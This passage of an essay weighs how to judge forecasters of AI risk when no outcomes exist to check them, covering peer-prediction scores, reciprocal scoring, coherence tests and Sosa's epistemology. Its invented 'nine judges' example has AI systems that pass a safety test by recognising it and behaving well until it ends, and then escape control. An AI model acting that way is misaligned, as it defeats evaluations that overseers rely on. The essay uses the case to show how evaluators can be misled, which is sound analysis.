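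The best reply is that some of the questions forecasters have already answered concern steps towards transformative AI, whereas an election is not a step towards an alien landing. Suppose instead that astronomers had spotted an object heading for Earth and that one forecaster had correctly predicted each of its changes of course. If she then said it would land, we would have good reason to listen, but much less reason to trust her about what the visitors wanted.

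AI milestones can serve as the changes of course. Some experts expect AI to speed up AI research, which would produce better AI and speed up the research further. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the Forecasting Research Institute says it designed a set of questions to test this mechanism. Someone who kept answering such questions correctly would show skill at predicting the process that may lead to transformative AI.

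*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 and written partly with such checks in mind, describes a series of steps from AI that writes code to AI far more capable than people. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the measurable steps had run at about 65 percent of the predicted speed, and they later raised the figure to about 75 percent. They were grading their own work, and other ways of averaging gave somewhat different figures. Still, a forecast that gets most of the steps right but overestimates the speed by a third has done better than most forecasts of AI.

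A milestone may not be a step in the process. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) compares estimates based on METR's tests with data from inside OpenAI and Google on how long a task AI can complete in real research. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If real research is what speeds up AI, someone who correctly predicted the test results may have predicted much less of the process than she seems to have.

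The process also has different kinds of steps. Cleo Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews a well-known 2021 essay in which Daniel Kokotajlo described what AI would be like in 2026. Kokotajlo was right that language models would become chatbots and then agents, and roughly right about the size of training runs. But in the same essay, and with the same care, he predicted a surge in AI propaganda and an internet divided into separate ideological zones, and these predictions mostly failed. Nardo argues that politics and culture will increasingly decide how AI turns out, so good records on the technical steps will matter less than before.

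Even an event that is a real step in the process may not test what people disagree about. In the 2022 tournament, the participants most and least concerned about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators. When two people give an event the same probability, its outcome isn't evidence for one person's view over the other's, however important the event is. Their disagreement must then be about something later.

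In the newer surveys, the median superforecaster gives an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. In 2022, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100. If extinction would come only after AGI, someone who holds both views must think that AGI, once it exists, has about a 0.48 percent chance of causing extinction by 2100. Becoming certain that AGI was coming would therefore raise her overall estimate only to that figure.

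A person could be wrong for years about how fast AI will advance, correct the error completely, and hardly change her view of the danger, because that view depends on what AGI would do and whether people could control it. Milestones about speed therefore give her critics little to test that view with.

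## Scoring judges without outcomes

When researchers cannot check a forecaster's views against outcomes, they can still compare her answers with other people's, or with her own answers to related questions. They can score these comparisons immediately, even for questions about the year 2100.

### Predicting what other forecasters will say

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed a method for questions that nobody will be able to resolve. An organiser recruits forecasters with good records, divides them into two groups that cannot talk to each other, and asks each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Her penalty grows with

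(her forecast − the other group's median)²

A low penalty directly shows only that she can predict what good forecasters will say. The hope is that her best way to predict them is to work out the truth, because the people in the other group are trying to work it out too.

Karger and colleagues illustrate how this could fail with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can say zero without any effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize if all three figures match. They could win without any effort by all saying zero. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, and everyone expects serious modelling to lead to the same figure, Bob and Charlie can win only by doing it too. So the method needs some conscientious forecasters and a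 question on which effort makes people's answers converge.

Scoring a forecaster by how close she is to the other forecasters' median can also give her a reason to hide what only she knows. If she has read an important article in a language the others cannot read, using it would take her further from their median. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10 percent chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent. Large teams work for facts that somebody else may find, but less well for an unusual and correct way of weighing the evidence.

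They tested the method in June 2021 with ten questions about the last day of that month, such as the price of oil, the temperature in Sydney and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, another competed for prizes for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and the third could win only by lottery. The table gives median errors in standard deviations from the lottery group's average, so lower numbers are better.

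| Group | Error of best guesses | Error of whole range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Prizes by lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prizes for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Prizes for matching the panel | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| The superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

People who tried to match the panel did as well on their best guesses as people who tried to match the outcome, but slightly worse when the researchers also counted each person's high and low estimates.

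Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that these participants were predicting superforecasters, not each other. They may have expected the superforecasters to be close to the truth, and the organisers scored the superforecasters against real outcomes. Two groups scored only against each other might behave differently. The experiment also compares kinds of reward, and shows that the prospect of a reciprocal score makes people forecast more carefully, but the people with the best reciprocal scores might still not be the best forecasters. Karger and colleagues wrote in their 2022 paper on existential risk that reciprocal scores and scores based on real outcomes are highly correlated, at least in the short run.

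In a second study, in the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen excellent forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19, and how many would die under each of 13 policies. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for lives saved in 2020. Together they expected the most from combining a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, which they thought would save over 40,000 lives. Nobody can check these estimates directly. Later research supported parts of the ranking, such as the small benefit of banning gatherings of more than 50 people, but found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders.

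The forecasts of total deaths could be checked against outcomes, and they were too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual number was nearly 379,000. The median forecast for 2021 was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. So forecasters can agree closely about which policies work and still badly underestimate how many people will die.

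### Rewarding honest answers

Economists have a longer tradition of paying people for answers that nobody can check. The simplest scheme pays two people if their answers match. Lehmann illustrates the drawback with a photograph of an Iberian lynx. An expert who recognises the species but expects everyone else to write "lynx" has a better chance of being paid if they write "lynx" too.

Peer prediction corrects for this by using each person's answer to forecast another's. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 percent of AI systems are dangerous, and that an inspector sees a warning sign in 80 percent of the dangerous ones and 10 percent of the safe ones. The chance that a second inspector will see a sign is then 57 percent if the first saw one and 14 percent if she did not. The organiser converts the first inspector's report into the matching probability and uses a Brier penalty to score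 it against the second inspector's report. If the first inspector expects the second to be honest, she minimises her expected penalty by reporting honestly too.

But the inspectors can do better still by colluding. Honest inspectors average a penalty of about 0.15. If they all agree never to report a warning sign, the average falls to about 0.02. Lehmann describes an experiment in which online workers played a simple game of this kind many times. They soon learned to coordinate on false reports, while workers on a fixed fee were more honest.

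The organiser also has to know the 20, 80 and 10 percent figures beforehand. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, which he published in 2004, avoids this by asking each person two questions: what she thinks, and what share of people will give each answer. If she gives answer k, her score is

ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

Here x̄ is the share of people who gave a particular answer, ȳ is the geometric mean of the shares that people predicted for it, and y is her prediction. The first part rewards her for giving an answer that is more common than people predicted. The second part is zero if she predicts the shares perfectly and negative otherwise. Prelec allows the second part to have a different weight.

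The first part encourages honesty because holding a view is some evidence that others hold it. Someone who believes that a system is dangerous should expect people who disagree with her to underestimate how common her view is, so she should expect her true opinion to be surprisingly popular. This reasoning assumes that everybody started with the same beliefs and differs only in what they have seen since, but Lehmann notes that starting beliefs are often very different.

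Lehmann also finds little evidence about how well the serum works. Most experimenters told participants that honesty would earn them the most, without explaining the formula, so the experiments tested the effect of being told this. Lehmann calls this "the intimidation method", and it seems to work. In one set of experiments, participants who were told that honesty paid most claimed to recognise fewer made-up names.

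Even a perfect truth serum would be of limited use for judging competence, though, because it would show only that people report what they believe, and hardly anyone doubts that Yudkowsky and Smith do.

### Finding the better forecasters in a crowd

The same calculations can be used to look for skill. Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, tried five scores that grade each forecaster using only the other forecasts. One of them, the surrogate scoring rule, replaces the missing outcome with a stand-in drawn at random from other people's forecasts, and then corrects for how often the stand-in is wrong. If it is wrong a share e of the time, whichever way the event turns out, the corrected penalty is

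[(1 − e) × penalty if the stand-in is right − e × penalty if it is wrong] / (1 − 2e)

Suppose a forecaster gives 80 percent to an event that happens, so her true Brier penalty is 0.04. Suppose also that the stand-in is wrong 20 percent of the time. Her corrected penalty is −0.16 when the stand-in is right and 0.84 when it is wrong. The average is 0.8 × (−0.16) + 0.2 × 0.84 = 0.04, which equals her true penalty.

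The analyst has to estimate e from the forecasts themselves, using how people's answers agree across many questions. This requires people to make their mistakes independently. Suppose the crowd shares a mistake, so that the stand-in is wrong 80 percent of the time while the analyst still thinks it is wrong 20 percent of the time. The forecaster's average penalty is now 0.64, which is what she would deserve if the event had not happened.

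Wang and colleagues tested the five scores on 14 sets of human forecasts, each from between 20 and about 3,000 people. They used each score to select the top tenth of forecasters, with a minimum of ten people, and averaged their forecasts. They looked at the outcomes only afterwards. On the Brier scale used earlier, the average penalty was 0.145 for a simple average of everyone's forecasts and about 0.11 for the selected group's average, whichever score they used. The selected forecasters were also more accurate individually. This is good evidence that agreement can be used to identify skilled forecasters when each has answered dozens of questions.

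In two of the 14 sets, however, all five selections did worse than the simple average. In one of these, the majority was right on only 62 percent of the questions. Wang and colleagues also warn against relying on the scores when forecasters have discussed the questions with each other, or when the forecasters are machines trained on similar data. Both warnings matter here because participants in the 2022 tournament discussed AI risk for months, and today's AI forecasters were trained on much the same text.

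Results from peer grading are less encouraging. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (Burrell and Schoenebeck, 2022) used simulations and real grades to test peer-prediction scores on students who grade each other's work. Most of the scores were poor measures of how well a student had graded, compared with simple baselines, and the scores that measured it best were also easy to cheat. Adding a realistic statistical model of graders' mistakes helped in some cases, but nobody has such a model for people who judge transformative AI.

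Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, suggest using a better-informed person's forecast as the stand-in for the outcome. People forecast one after another, each having seen all the earlier forecasts, until the market stops at random. The organiser pays most of them according to how much they moved the forecast towards the last one. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen prove that honesty is an equilibrium if people share the same starting beliefs and each adds evidence that is independent of the others', conditional on the true outcome. The last person has then seen the most evidence, but if people mostly repeat a few well-known arguments about AI, much of what she has seen is the same evidence repeated.

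### What the best peer-predictors thought about AI

The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring for its questions about years after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted those of the superforecasters and the experts. In both groups, people who predicted their peers well tended to give lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction. The median AI expert gave a 12 percent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, but the figure was 3 percent among the fifth of experts with the best reciprocal scores. The best-scoring fifth of superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088 percent, compared with 0.38 percent for all superforecasters.

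If good reciprocal scores indicate good judgment, this is evidence that the risk is low. But superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters; the two groups predicted experts equally well. Many superforecasters belong to a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with each other, so some of them may have known what their friends would say.

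People also tend to assume that others think as they do, so a participant whose own estimate was close to the superforecasters' low median would have had an advantage in predicting that median, however she reached her estimate. And since accuracy on the tournament's resolved questions hardly correlated with worry, the low estimates of the best peer-predictors are weak evidence that more accurate people worry less.

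### Checking a judge against herself

A score can also leave other people out altogether. Shanteau, who listed the kinds of task that produce experts, developed one with the psychologist David Weiss from an idea of the statistician William Cochran. They reasoned that an expert should give different answers to different cases and similar answers when the same case comes up again. An examiner therefore gives the judge each case m times, disguising the repeats, and calculates the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau ratio:

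m × variance of her average answers to different cases / average variance of her answers to the same case

The numerator measures discrimination and the denominator measures inconsistency. Someone who answers at random will score about 1. Someone who gives every AI system the same 10 percent risk is perfectly consistent but does not discriminate at all. Weiss and Shanteau regard a high ratio as necessary for expertise but not sufficient, because a person can apply a bad rule consistently.

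Coherence checks test whether a forecaster's probabilities fit together. For example, the chance that something happens by 2030 cannot be higher than the chance that it happens by 2050, though one participant in the 2022 tournament recalled colleagues who broke this rule. If a forecaster thinks there is a 60 percent chance that people keep control of AI until 2050 and a 60 percent chance that they lose it by then, someone can sell her a bet on each outcome for 60 cents, with each bet paying $1 if it wins. The seller collects $1.20 and pays out $1 whatever happens.

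Daniel Paleka and colleagues used the size of such guaranteed profits to score AI forecasters. Their system automatically generates related questions, collects the AI's answers and measures how badly they conflict. The more consistent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores on questions that resolved later. This is encouraging because the consistency score is available immediately. Researchers have also found that training a small AI model on forecasting questions with known answers improved its accuracy and the consistency of its long-term predictions.

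But coherent beliefs can be completely wrong. Smith could give a probability of zero to AGI and to every event that requires it. Yudkowsky could give a probability near one to extinction if people build AGI by present methods. Both could pass every coherence check, yet at least one would be badly mistaken.

Mark Himmelstein and colleagues have taken a more practical approach with short tests of forecasting proficiency. The tasks include continuing a number series and revising a probability given new evidence, and the scores help predict who will forecast accurately. Such tests could save an organiser months of waiting for a track record. But the tests measure general abilities that help with ordinary forecasts, so anyone who uses them to choose a judge of transformative AI is again assuming that skill transfers to that subject.

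### Nine judges with the same mistake

An invented example shows how these scores can go wrong. Ten judges estimate the chance that each of six AI systems will escape its operators' control within a year. Three of the systems have passed a safety test and three have failed it. Nine judges took the same course, where they were taught that systems that pass are safer, so they give 10 percent to each system that passed and 40 percent to each that failed. But the three systems passed because they recognised the test and behaved well until it was over. Their true risk is 40 percent, and the risk for the weaker systems that failed is 10 percent. Only Tess, the tenth judge, has worked this out.

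The judges assess every system twice. The nine are very steady. Their answers fall one percentage point above and below their averages, while Tess's fall five points above and below hers. An organiser also asks the judges whether passing the test makes a system safer. The nine say yes, and each expects 95 percent of the group to say yes. Tess says no but expects 80 percent to say yes.

| Score | Each of the nine | Tess |
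|---|---|---|
| Penalty for distance from the others' median (lower is better) | 0 | 0.09 |
| Consistency ratio (higher is better) | 270 | 11 |
| Truth serum (higher is better) | −0.06 | 0.52 |
| Extra Brier penalty for missing the true risk (lower is better) | 0.09 | 0 |

The first and last rows use each judge's average answers. The nine look excellent on agreement and consistency, and Tess looks poor, although only her estimates are right. The nine agree because they took the same course, which also made them consistent by giving them a simple rule.

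The truth serum does pick out Tess, because 10 percent of people said no, while the group had predicted only about 6 percent. If the course had been right and Tess wrong, only the last row would be reversed. The first three would stay the same, so she would have received the same score from the serum.

Scores that measure agreement or consistency track reliability only in fields where these correlate with truth. Karger and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Paleka and colleagues all showed this correlation by comparing the scores with outcomes. Anyone who applies the scores to transformative AI has to assume that the correlation holds there too.

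### Forecasts that converge on an old number

Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar objection to reciprocal scoring in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They accept that it has worked in some real settings but deny that it overcomes the lack of similar past cases or the difficulty of scoring rare events. The formula illustrates the second problem: if the other group's median is one in a million, a forecaster who says 1 percent receives a penalty of only 0.0001, even though her figure is 10,000 times that median.

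They also doubt two of the method's assumptions: that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth, and that forecasters have no easier way to predict each other. If there is little evidence about extinction from AI, more effort may not help much. And since the tournament published its medians, a forecaster can look them up and adjust them slightly. In the pandemic example, this would be like telling Anna, Bob and Charlie that the last group had said 100 million. Estimates might then become more similar over the years, and people might mistake this for growing knowledge.

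Karger and colleagues, who defend the method, anticipated some of this in their 2022 paper. They call such scores a "silver-standard" and advise treating them warily, as imperfect proxies for accuracy. They would trust such a score only when it reduces random variation or bias in people's estimates, or helps to predict events that can be checked. They also suggest asking forecasters to predict the other team's median alongside every long-range question, which would give the forecasters some feedback within days. Lehmann cites a 2025 study by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues in which scoring people against a combined forecast improved their judgments of unlikely events about as much as the Brier score did.

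These are reasonable replies to anyone who thinks the method is worthless. But the checks that Karger and colleagues propose still depend on outcomes, mostly over the next few years. They can show that a score is useful for questions about those outcomes, but not whether it is useful for questions about extinction. Organisers could avoid the influence of published medians by recruiting people who have not seen them, but those people would still have little evidence to work with.

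### What follows from a low score or a high one

For a virtue reliabilist, some low scores can count heavily against competence. If a forecaster gives 60 percent both to keeping control and to losing it, at least one of those figures is wrong by ten percentage points or more, and an examiner can see this before the outcome is known. A consistency ratio near 1 means that her answers hardly depend on the system she is judging. Even if some of them are right, they don't show that she can tell dangerous systems from safe ones. The fault might be in what Sosa calls her shape, since tired people also contradict themselves. An examiner should therefore test her again on another day.

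A low score for agreement, by contrast, can show that not everyone in a group is competent without identifying who isn't, as in Tess's case. If two judges give opposite answers to 60 percent of a set of yes-or-no questions, one of them is wrong on each of those questions. Their error rates must therefore add up to at least 60 percent, so they cannot both be right 75 percent of the time.

A high score is harder to use, because competence is always competence at some aim. Someone who reliably predicts the median of a panel deserves credit for competence at predicting panels. This is competence at judging AI risk only if the panel's view depends on the truth about AI and she would follow the truth where the panel did not. Similarly, if a curtain hid the hoop from Henry, he could still watch Geraldine's arm. If her throws flew off in all directions, he could conclude that she was missing most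 of them. If they all left her hand at the same angle and speed, he couldn't tell whether she was hitting every time or missing every time by the same distance.

A high score should raise an observer's opinion of a judge less if many incompetent judges would score as well. Suppose that 20 out of 100 judges of transformative AI are competent, and that 18 of those 20 pass a coherence check, along with 40 of the other 80. The chance that a judge is competent is 20 percent before the check, about 31 percent if she passes, and about 5 percent if she fails. An observer can count how many judges pass, but without outcomes or some other independent check, she can only guess how many of them are competent.

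## Judging, guessing or suspending judgment when competence cannot be checked

Someone who makes judgments about transformative AI has no more outcomes to check her own competence against than an observer does. She still has to decide whether to answer a question about it at all. Sosa discusses that decision using the example of an eye exam, in which a patient is a better judge than he feels he is.

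### Right answers on the bottom row

Carter quotes the example from Sosa's 2015 book, *Judgment and Agency*. Sosa imagines himself as the patient in an eye test, reading letters that shrink from line to line. Near the bottom he reaches a line where he is no longer sure whether he sees an E or an F, or an F or a P, but he carries on because the test requires an answer. Suppose he gets every letter on that line right, year after year, without knowing it. He feels as if he is guessing, even though his eyesight is reliable on that line.

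The technician can discover this quickly because she has the answer key. If the line has five letters and the patient has narrowed each one down to three possibilities, someone picking blindly among the three would get the whole line right once in 243 attempts, and two lines in a row once in 59,049. So the technician has grounds to credit the patient with a competence he doesn't know he has until she tells him.

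Sosa says that the patient's answers on the bottom row are animal knowledge, since he gets them right through good eyesight and not by luck. But it is a very low grade of animal knowledge, because the patient doesn't even believe his answers. Sosa also denies that they are judgments. In his sense, a person judges only if she is trying to answer aptly as well as correctly. The patient just wants to name the right letter, like a quiz contestant who wants the prize and doesn't mind winning it by a lucky guess.

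For the patient's guesses about the small letters to become the kind of knowledge he has about the big letters at the top, he needs good evidence that he is still reliable when the letters are small, which the technician can give him. More confidence would not be enough, because a therapist could make him feel sure of the small letters without improving his position at all.

Nobody has the correct answer against which to check people's judgments about whether humanity will lose control of AI. Some people who feel they are guessing may be reliable, and others who feel certain may be wrong, but neither they nor their listeners can tell the two groups apart.

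### Diana's choice of target

An archer in a competition has to shoot when her turn comes, but Sosa's huntress, Diana, can choose her shots, so her skill includes choosing them well. In one version of the story, she has drunk a lot of wine and shoots at a running rabbit in twilight fog. She thinks she has little chance of hitting it, but she is better than she realises and hits it because of her skill.

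Her shot is apt, but Sosa denies that it is fully apt, because she did not base it on a competent assessment that she would succeed aptly. She took a shot she thought was bad, and she was lucky to be wrong about her chances.

Hunters have standards for such choices. In his interview with Marshall, Sosa says that whether a shot is too risky depends on matters inside the hunt, such as how many arrows are left and whether better targets are likely to appear. Experienced observers would tend to agree. The needs of Diana's family don't count, because they have no bearing on how good a hunting shot is.

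Sosa (2015) applies the same idea to belief in *Knowledge, Reflection, and Action*. Before answering a question, a person should assess her skill at answering such questions, the shape she is in, and her situation. The assessment can be quick and even unconscious. When Diana sees a rabbit, she can draw on thousands of earlier shots. A forecaster of transformative AI can tell whether she is tired, but she has little basis for judging whether her skill extends to this question or whether her evidence is good enough. So even if her answer about losing control of AI is apt, it can hardly be fully apt at present. Experienced observers also disagree about how much risk of error is too much in this field.

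Buhr and colleagues object that full aptness leads to a regress. If a shot is better when a competent assessment guides it, the assessment should be better when a further assessment guides it, and so on without end. Sosa answers that each further assessment adds less, that people soon reach the limit of what they can do, and that nobody is at fault for failing to do the impossible. This answer is reasonable for a huntress like Diana, who could use her earlier shots to assess her competence and then stop. But the forecaster has difficulty with even that first assessment. Buhr and colleagues would end the regress by letting people gain confidence from checking that their beliefs fit together. That doesn't help much, since Yudkowsky and Smith could both pass such a check.

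### Whether a reliable guesser knows

Carter thinks Sosa is too generous to the patient. He compares Diana with a basketball player who shoots from just inside his reliable range but has never thought about where that range ends. Unlike the player, who has no opinion about his chances, Diana thinks hers are low. Carter argues that such an opinion counts against a performance in a way that mere ignorance does not. Philosophers call a belief or doubt of this kind a defeater.

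The patient has one too, because he believes he is guessing. Carter makes the point with chicken sexers, who sort newly hatched chicks into males and females very reliably but can't say how they do it. If a chicken sexer believes her verdicts, she has animal knowledge. If she sincerely says that she is only guessing, Carter denies that she knows, even though she is just as accurate. His explanation draws on William James's observation that people want both to believe truths and to avoid errors, and that these aims conflict. Someone who guesses cares more about hitting on the truth and accepts a higher risk of error than knowledge allows. Carter grants that a guess can still be apt.

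One could reply that defeaters destroy only ordinary knowledge, which involves belief, and not the patient's lower kind. Carter finds this arbitrary. If a doubt is serious enough to take away knowledge from someone who believes, it is hard to see why someone who merely guesses should keep it. A defender of Sosa could answer that the lower kind was only meant to credit the patient's eyesight, which his doubts do not harm. The technician will rightly record the same score however the patient feels. But the patient can't do much with this knowledge, since he wouldn't rely on any of the letters if something depended on his being right. He deserves the credit Sosa gives him, but Carter seems right that "knowledge" is a misleading word for what he has.

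The dispute affects how listeners should treat modest forecasters. Suppose two people are equally reliable about AI, but one says "I believe" and the other says "I'm only guessing". On Carter's view, only the first can know. But a listener who wants accurate forecasts has no reason to prefer the first, and if she rewards confident speech, she will get more of it from everyone, reliable or not.

Another of Carter's characters is closer to a careful forecaster. Elodin has bet that he can recite more digits of pi than his friends, and he will lose if he makes a single mistake. From his practice records he concludes that he is reliable enough to attempt 40 digits. A friend tells him the records support only 39. Elodin thinks the friend is wrong but can't rule it out, so he accepts that he doesn't know whether he is reliable enough. He gives the fortieth digit anyway, and it is correct. Carter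 classes this as a cautious guess that falls short of knowledge.

Many people who forecast the effects of AI are in a similar position. They think their methods are sound, but they know that capable colleagues disagree and can't show that those colleagues are mistaken. Unlike Elodin, who could settle the matter after the bet by checking his records, they have no records that would settle their disagreement.

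### The demand for an independent check

The nearest thing to a debate about this problem concerns philosophy itself. Philosophers often test a theory against intuitions about particular cases, such as the verdict that Gettier's job applicant did not know that the man who would get the job had ten coins in his pocket. Robert Cummins notes in *Reflections on reflective equilibrium* (1998) that this looks like ordinary science, where researchers adjust theories to fit observations and sometimes reject an observation because it conflicts with a good theory.

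Scientists can check their instruments. Irikefe's *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions* recounts Cummins's example of Galileo, whose critics wondered whether the mountains he saw on the moon came from a fault in the telescope. The right response was to point it at something whose size, shape and distance people already knew. Cummins argues that philosophers can't check intuition this way. They can't test it against other intuitions, and experts' intuitions need checking as much as anyone's. They could test it against a complete theory of knowledge or justice if they had reached the theory in some other way, but then they could answer their questions from the theory and would no longer need intuition. Cummins therefore concludes that intuition is "epistemologically useless".

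The same could be said of a forecast about losing control of AI, since people could check it against the outcome but would no longer need it by then.

Ernest Sosa replied to Cummins that perception and memory would fail this test too. Irikefe illustrates the reply with an eye exam like the one above. The examiner has to use her own eyes to compare the patient's answers with the chart. Someone else may have tested her eyes, but that person had to use sight too. People can check sight against touch or hearing, but nobody has checked all the senses without using any of them. In *Scepticism about intuition* (2006), David Sosa likewise doubts that scepticism about intuition is more reasonable than scepticism about our other faculties.

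William Alston studied the general problem in the 1980s and 1990s. A person might argue that her senses are reliable by listing many occasions when they were accurate, but she knows they were accurate only by using her senses. Alston called such arguments epistemically circular. He allowed that they could justify their conclusion if the senses really are reliable, but a believer in crystal balls could construct the same argument by consulting the ball. Roxanne made this mistake with her fuel gauge. Alston concluded that people can't prove their senses reliable without circularity, but that it is still sensible to keep using them because they are firmly established and people have nothing better.

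Ernest Sosa is less worried by the circle. In the interview with Marshall, he points out that scientists used their eyes to learn how the optic nerve and the retina work, and so to explain why eyesight is reliable, and he sees nothing wrong with that. Anyone who wants a general account of how people know things must use some human faculty to find it, and the account must then cover that faculty too. Sosa thinks we should stop wishing to avoid this, because nobody could.

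Sosa was defending basic faculties such as eyesight, which people have to use in any inquiry. His argument therefore doesn't show that, because nobody has independently checked eyesight, nobody should demand a check on AI forecasters. Forecasting the effects of AI is not basic in this way, since a person who refuses to rely on these forecasts can still use her eyes, her memory and the rest of science. People can check a weather forecaster by looking out of the window, and they could check forecasts of losing control of AI in the same way if they had the outcomes.

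### Whether errors would come to light

Jonathan Weinberg offered a test in 2007 that was meant to be fairer than Cummins's. All our sources of belief sometimes mislead us, so he called a source "hopeful" if we can detect and correct its errors. Buhr and colleagues describe someone so drunk that he sees two of everything. He can tell that there is only one object because he can touch and hear only one. He can do this without first proving that his hands and ears are reliable, so eyesight passes the test.

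In a later paper, *The Methodological Necessity of Experimental Philosophy*, Weinberg argues that philosophy's usual methods do not give philosophers an adequate way to find their own biases and errors. He thinks they also need some methods from the sciences.

According to *Some hope for intuitions* (2010), a reply to Weinberg's 2007 test, a source can provide evidence without being hopeful, and intuitions come close to being hopeful anyway if they are reliable. Perrin also objects to the test in *The Failure of Hope as an Epistemic Standard*. The test may be too strict as a condition on having evidence, since a person could have a reliable source whose rare errors nobody can catch, just as Norman could be clairvoyant with no sign of it. But if errors never come to light, someone deciding whether to rely on another person's source can't distinguish a reliable source from one that has been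 wrong all along. Weinberg's test seems sensible for that purpose.

Weinberg and four colleagues also proposed checking a source in some cases and extending the result to others. This requires some cases in which people already have good reason to trust the source, and an account of how it works that explains why it should do equally well in the others. In *Intuition & Calibration*, they conclude that philosophers have no good way to do this for intuition yet, though they might find one.

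Irikefe argues that people are good at telling whether somebody knows something in everyday life, and that philosophers use the same ability to judge philosophical cases. He trusts it only for cases that could easily happen, such as one in which a man phones a hospital to ask about his wife and the hospital has another patient of the same name. He would not trust intuitions about Swampman, because the world would have to work very differently for such a creature to appear. He compares the ability to that of a chess player, who can make sense of an unfamiliar position because the board and the pieces are the same.

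He also cites evidence that people's intuitions are steadier than some philosophers feared. A 2001 study found that people from different cultures disagreed about a Gettier case, but later studies did not replicate this result. In one, researchers gave the hospital case to people in 23 countries, and about 70 to 90 percent of them denied that the man had knowledge. Agreement doesn't prove that they were right, but researchers could at least test whether the verdict varied with culture.

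Forecasts of AI milestones do well on Weinberg's test, because forecasters have discovered that they underestimated progress and many have changed their forecasts. Forecasts of losing control of AI do much worse. An examiner can detect probabilities that contradict one another or change with the wording of the question, but nothing available today would expose a consistent forecaster who puts the risk ten times too high or too low.

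The partial check is no more promising. Milestones could serve as the trusted cases, but nobody has a tested account of why skill at predicting them should extend to systems that might resist control. In Irikefe's terms, the forecaster would have to know that the board and the pieces will stay the same, and much of the disagreement is about whether they will. So forecasts of milestones resemble perception, while forecasts of losing control resemble intuitions about Swampman. Cummins set the standard too high, but forecasts of losing control also fail the lower standard that perception meets. They don't even have the broad agreement that people reach about the hospital case. In the 2022 tournament, the typical expert's and the typical superforecaster's estimates of the probability of extinction from AI differed by a factor of about eight.

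### When to hold back

Sosa thinks a person considering a question can suspend judgment, just as the archer Diana can lower her bow, and that suspending can be as skilful as judging. His rule is to judge if and only if one would judge aptly. A person can break it by answering when she isn't reliable enough, or by holding back when she is. Greco explains that Sosa takes judging and suspending to share this aim, which is how Sosa fits suspension into a theory about attempts even though suspending looks like not making an attempt.

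Sosa argues that to suspend judgment on a question, someone must intend to answer neither yes nor no. Lacking both belief and disbelief isn't enough, because someone who is still thinking lacks both and hasn't yet decided whether to suspend. Someone who suspends properly has considered how likely she would be to get the question right. She may suspend provisionally, while she waits for more evidence, or as a settled conclusion to her inquiry.

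The rule doesn't require anyone to suspend judgment about everything related to AI. A forecaster with a good record of predicting test scores a year ahead can competently assess her chances of being right about next year's. But some people give flat answers to the largest questions. Yudkowsky claims that AGI built by present methods will almost certainly kill everyone, and Smith claims that AGI is impossible. A person who has no good grounds to think herself competent on such a question should suspend judgment, at least provisionally. A convincing argument could supply those grounds, but only if she is a competent judge of its premises. Both men's arguments rest on premises that many informed people reject.

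High stakes can give people a strong reason to act without making anyone a better judge of what will happen. This is Sosa's point about Diana's hungry family, and it also applies to people who feel that the danger from AI is too serious for anyone to suspend judgment.

The rule is awkward for Vera, the one person in a thousand who happens to weigh the evidence about AI reliably. She would judge aptly, so she breaks the rule if she does not judge. But she cannot know that she would judge aptly, and if she does judge, she is entitled to do so only by luck. Sosa accepts that a person can be in a position where she will fall short whatever she does, and Vera seems to be in that position.

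Sosa discusses a similar conflict between a good faculty and the evidence about its reliability. A woman remembers that someone mistreated her at noon on a certain day in her childhood, and her memory of it is excellent. Later she learns that such memories are much less reliable than people think. Her own memory is still excellent, but she can no longer defend it. Sosa thinks that when she examines the matter carefully, or speaks in a setting such as a court, she must go by the reasons she has now, even if they are less reliable than her memory.

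Vera would be in this position if she testified to a parliament about AI. By Sosa's standard, she should not simply announce her verdict. The public would then lose one reliable opinion, but if the other 999 followed the same rule, it would be spared many unreliable ones that sound the same.

### Must a judge aim at more than the truth?

Sosa's rule depends on his view that anyone who judges is trying to be apt. *A Simpler Model of Judgment* argues instead that a person who judges is only trying to answer correctly. One reason is that aptness is a philosopher's concept, and it seems far too demanding to require that concept of everyone who judges that it is raining. Sosa can reply that the aim may be implicit, but according to the paper, even an implicit aim requires some understanding of what one is aiming at. Greco raises a related doubt by asking how typical such aims are of human knowledge,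 and when people would acquire them.

The paper also argues that the extra aim doesn't separate judging from guessing. Sosa admits that someone who makes an educated guess also wants to get the answer through skill, at least to some degree. He could say that a judge aims at a higher degree of aptness, enough for knowledge. He also says that the judge must be confident enough in both her answer and her way of reaching it. But the paper argues that if confidence makes the difference, Sosa doesn't need to give the judge a more complicated aim.

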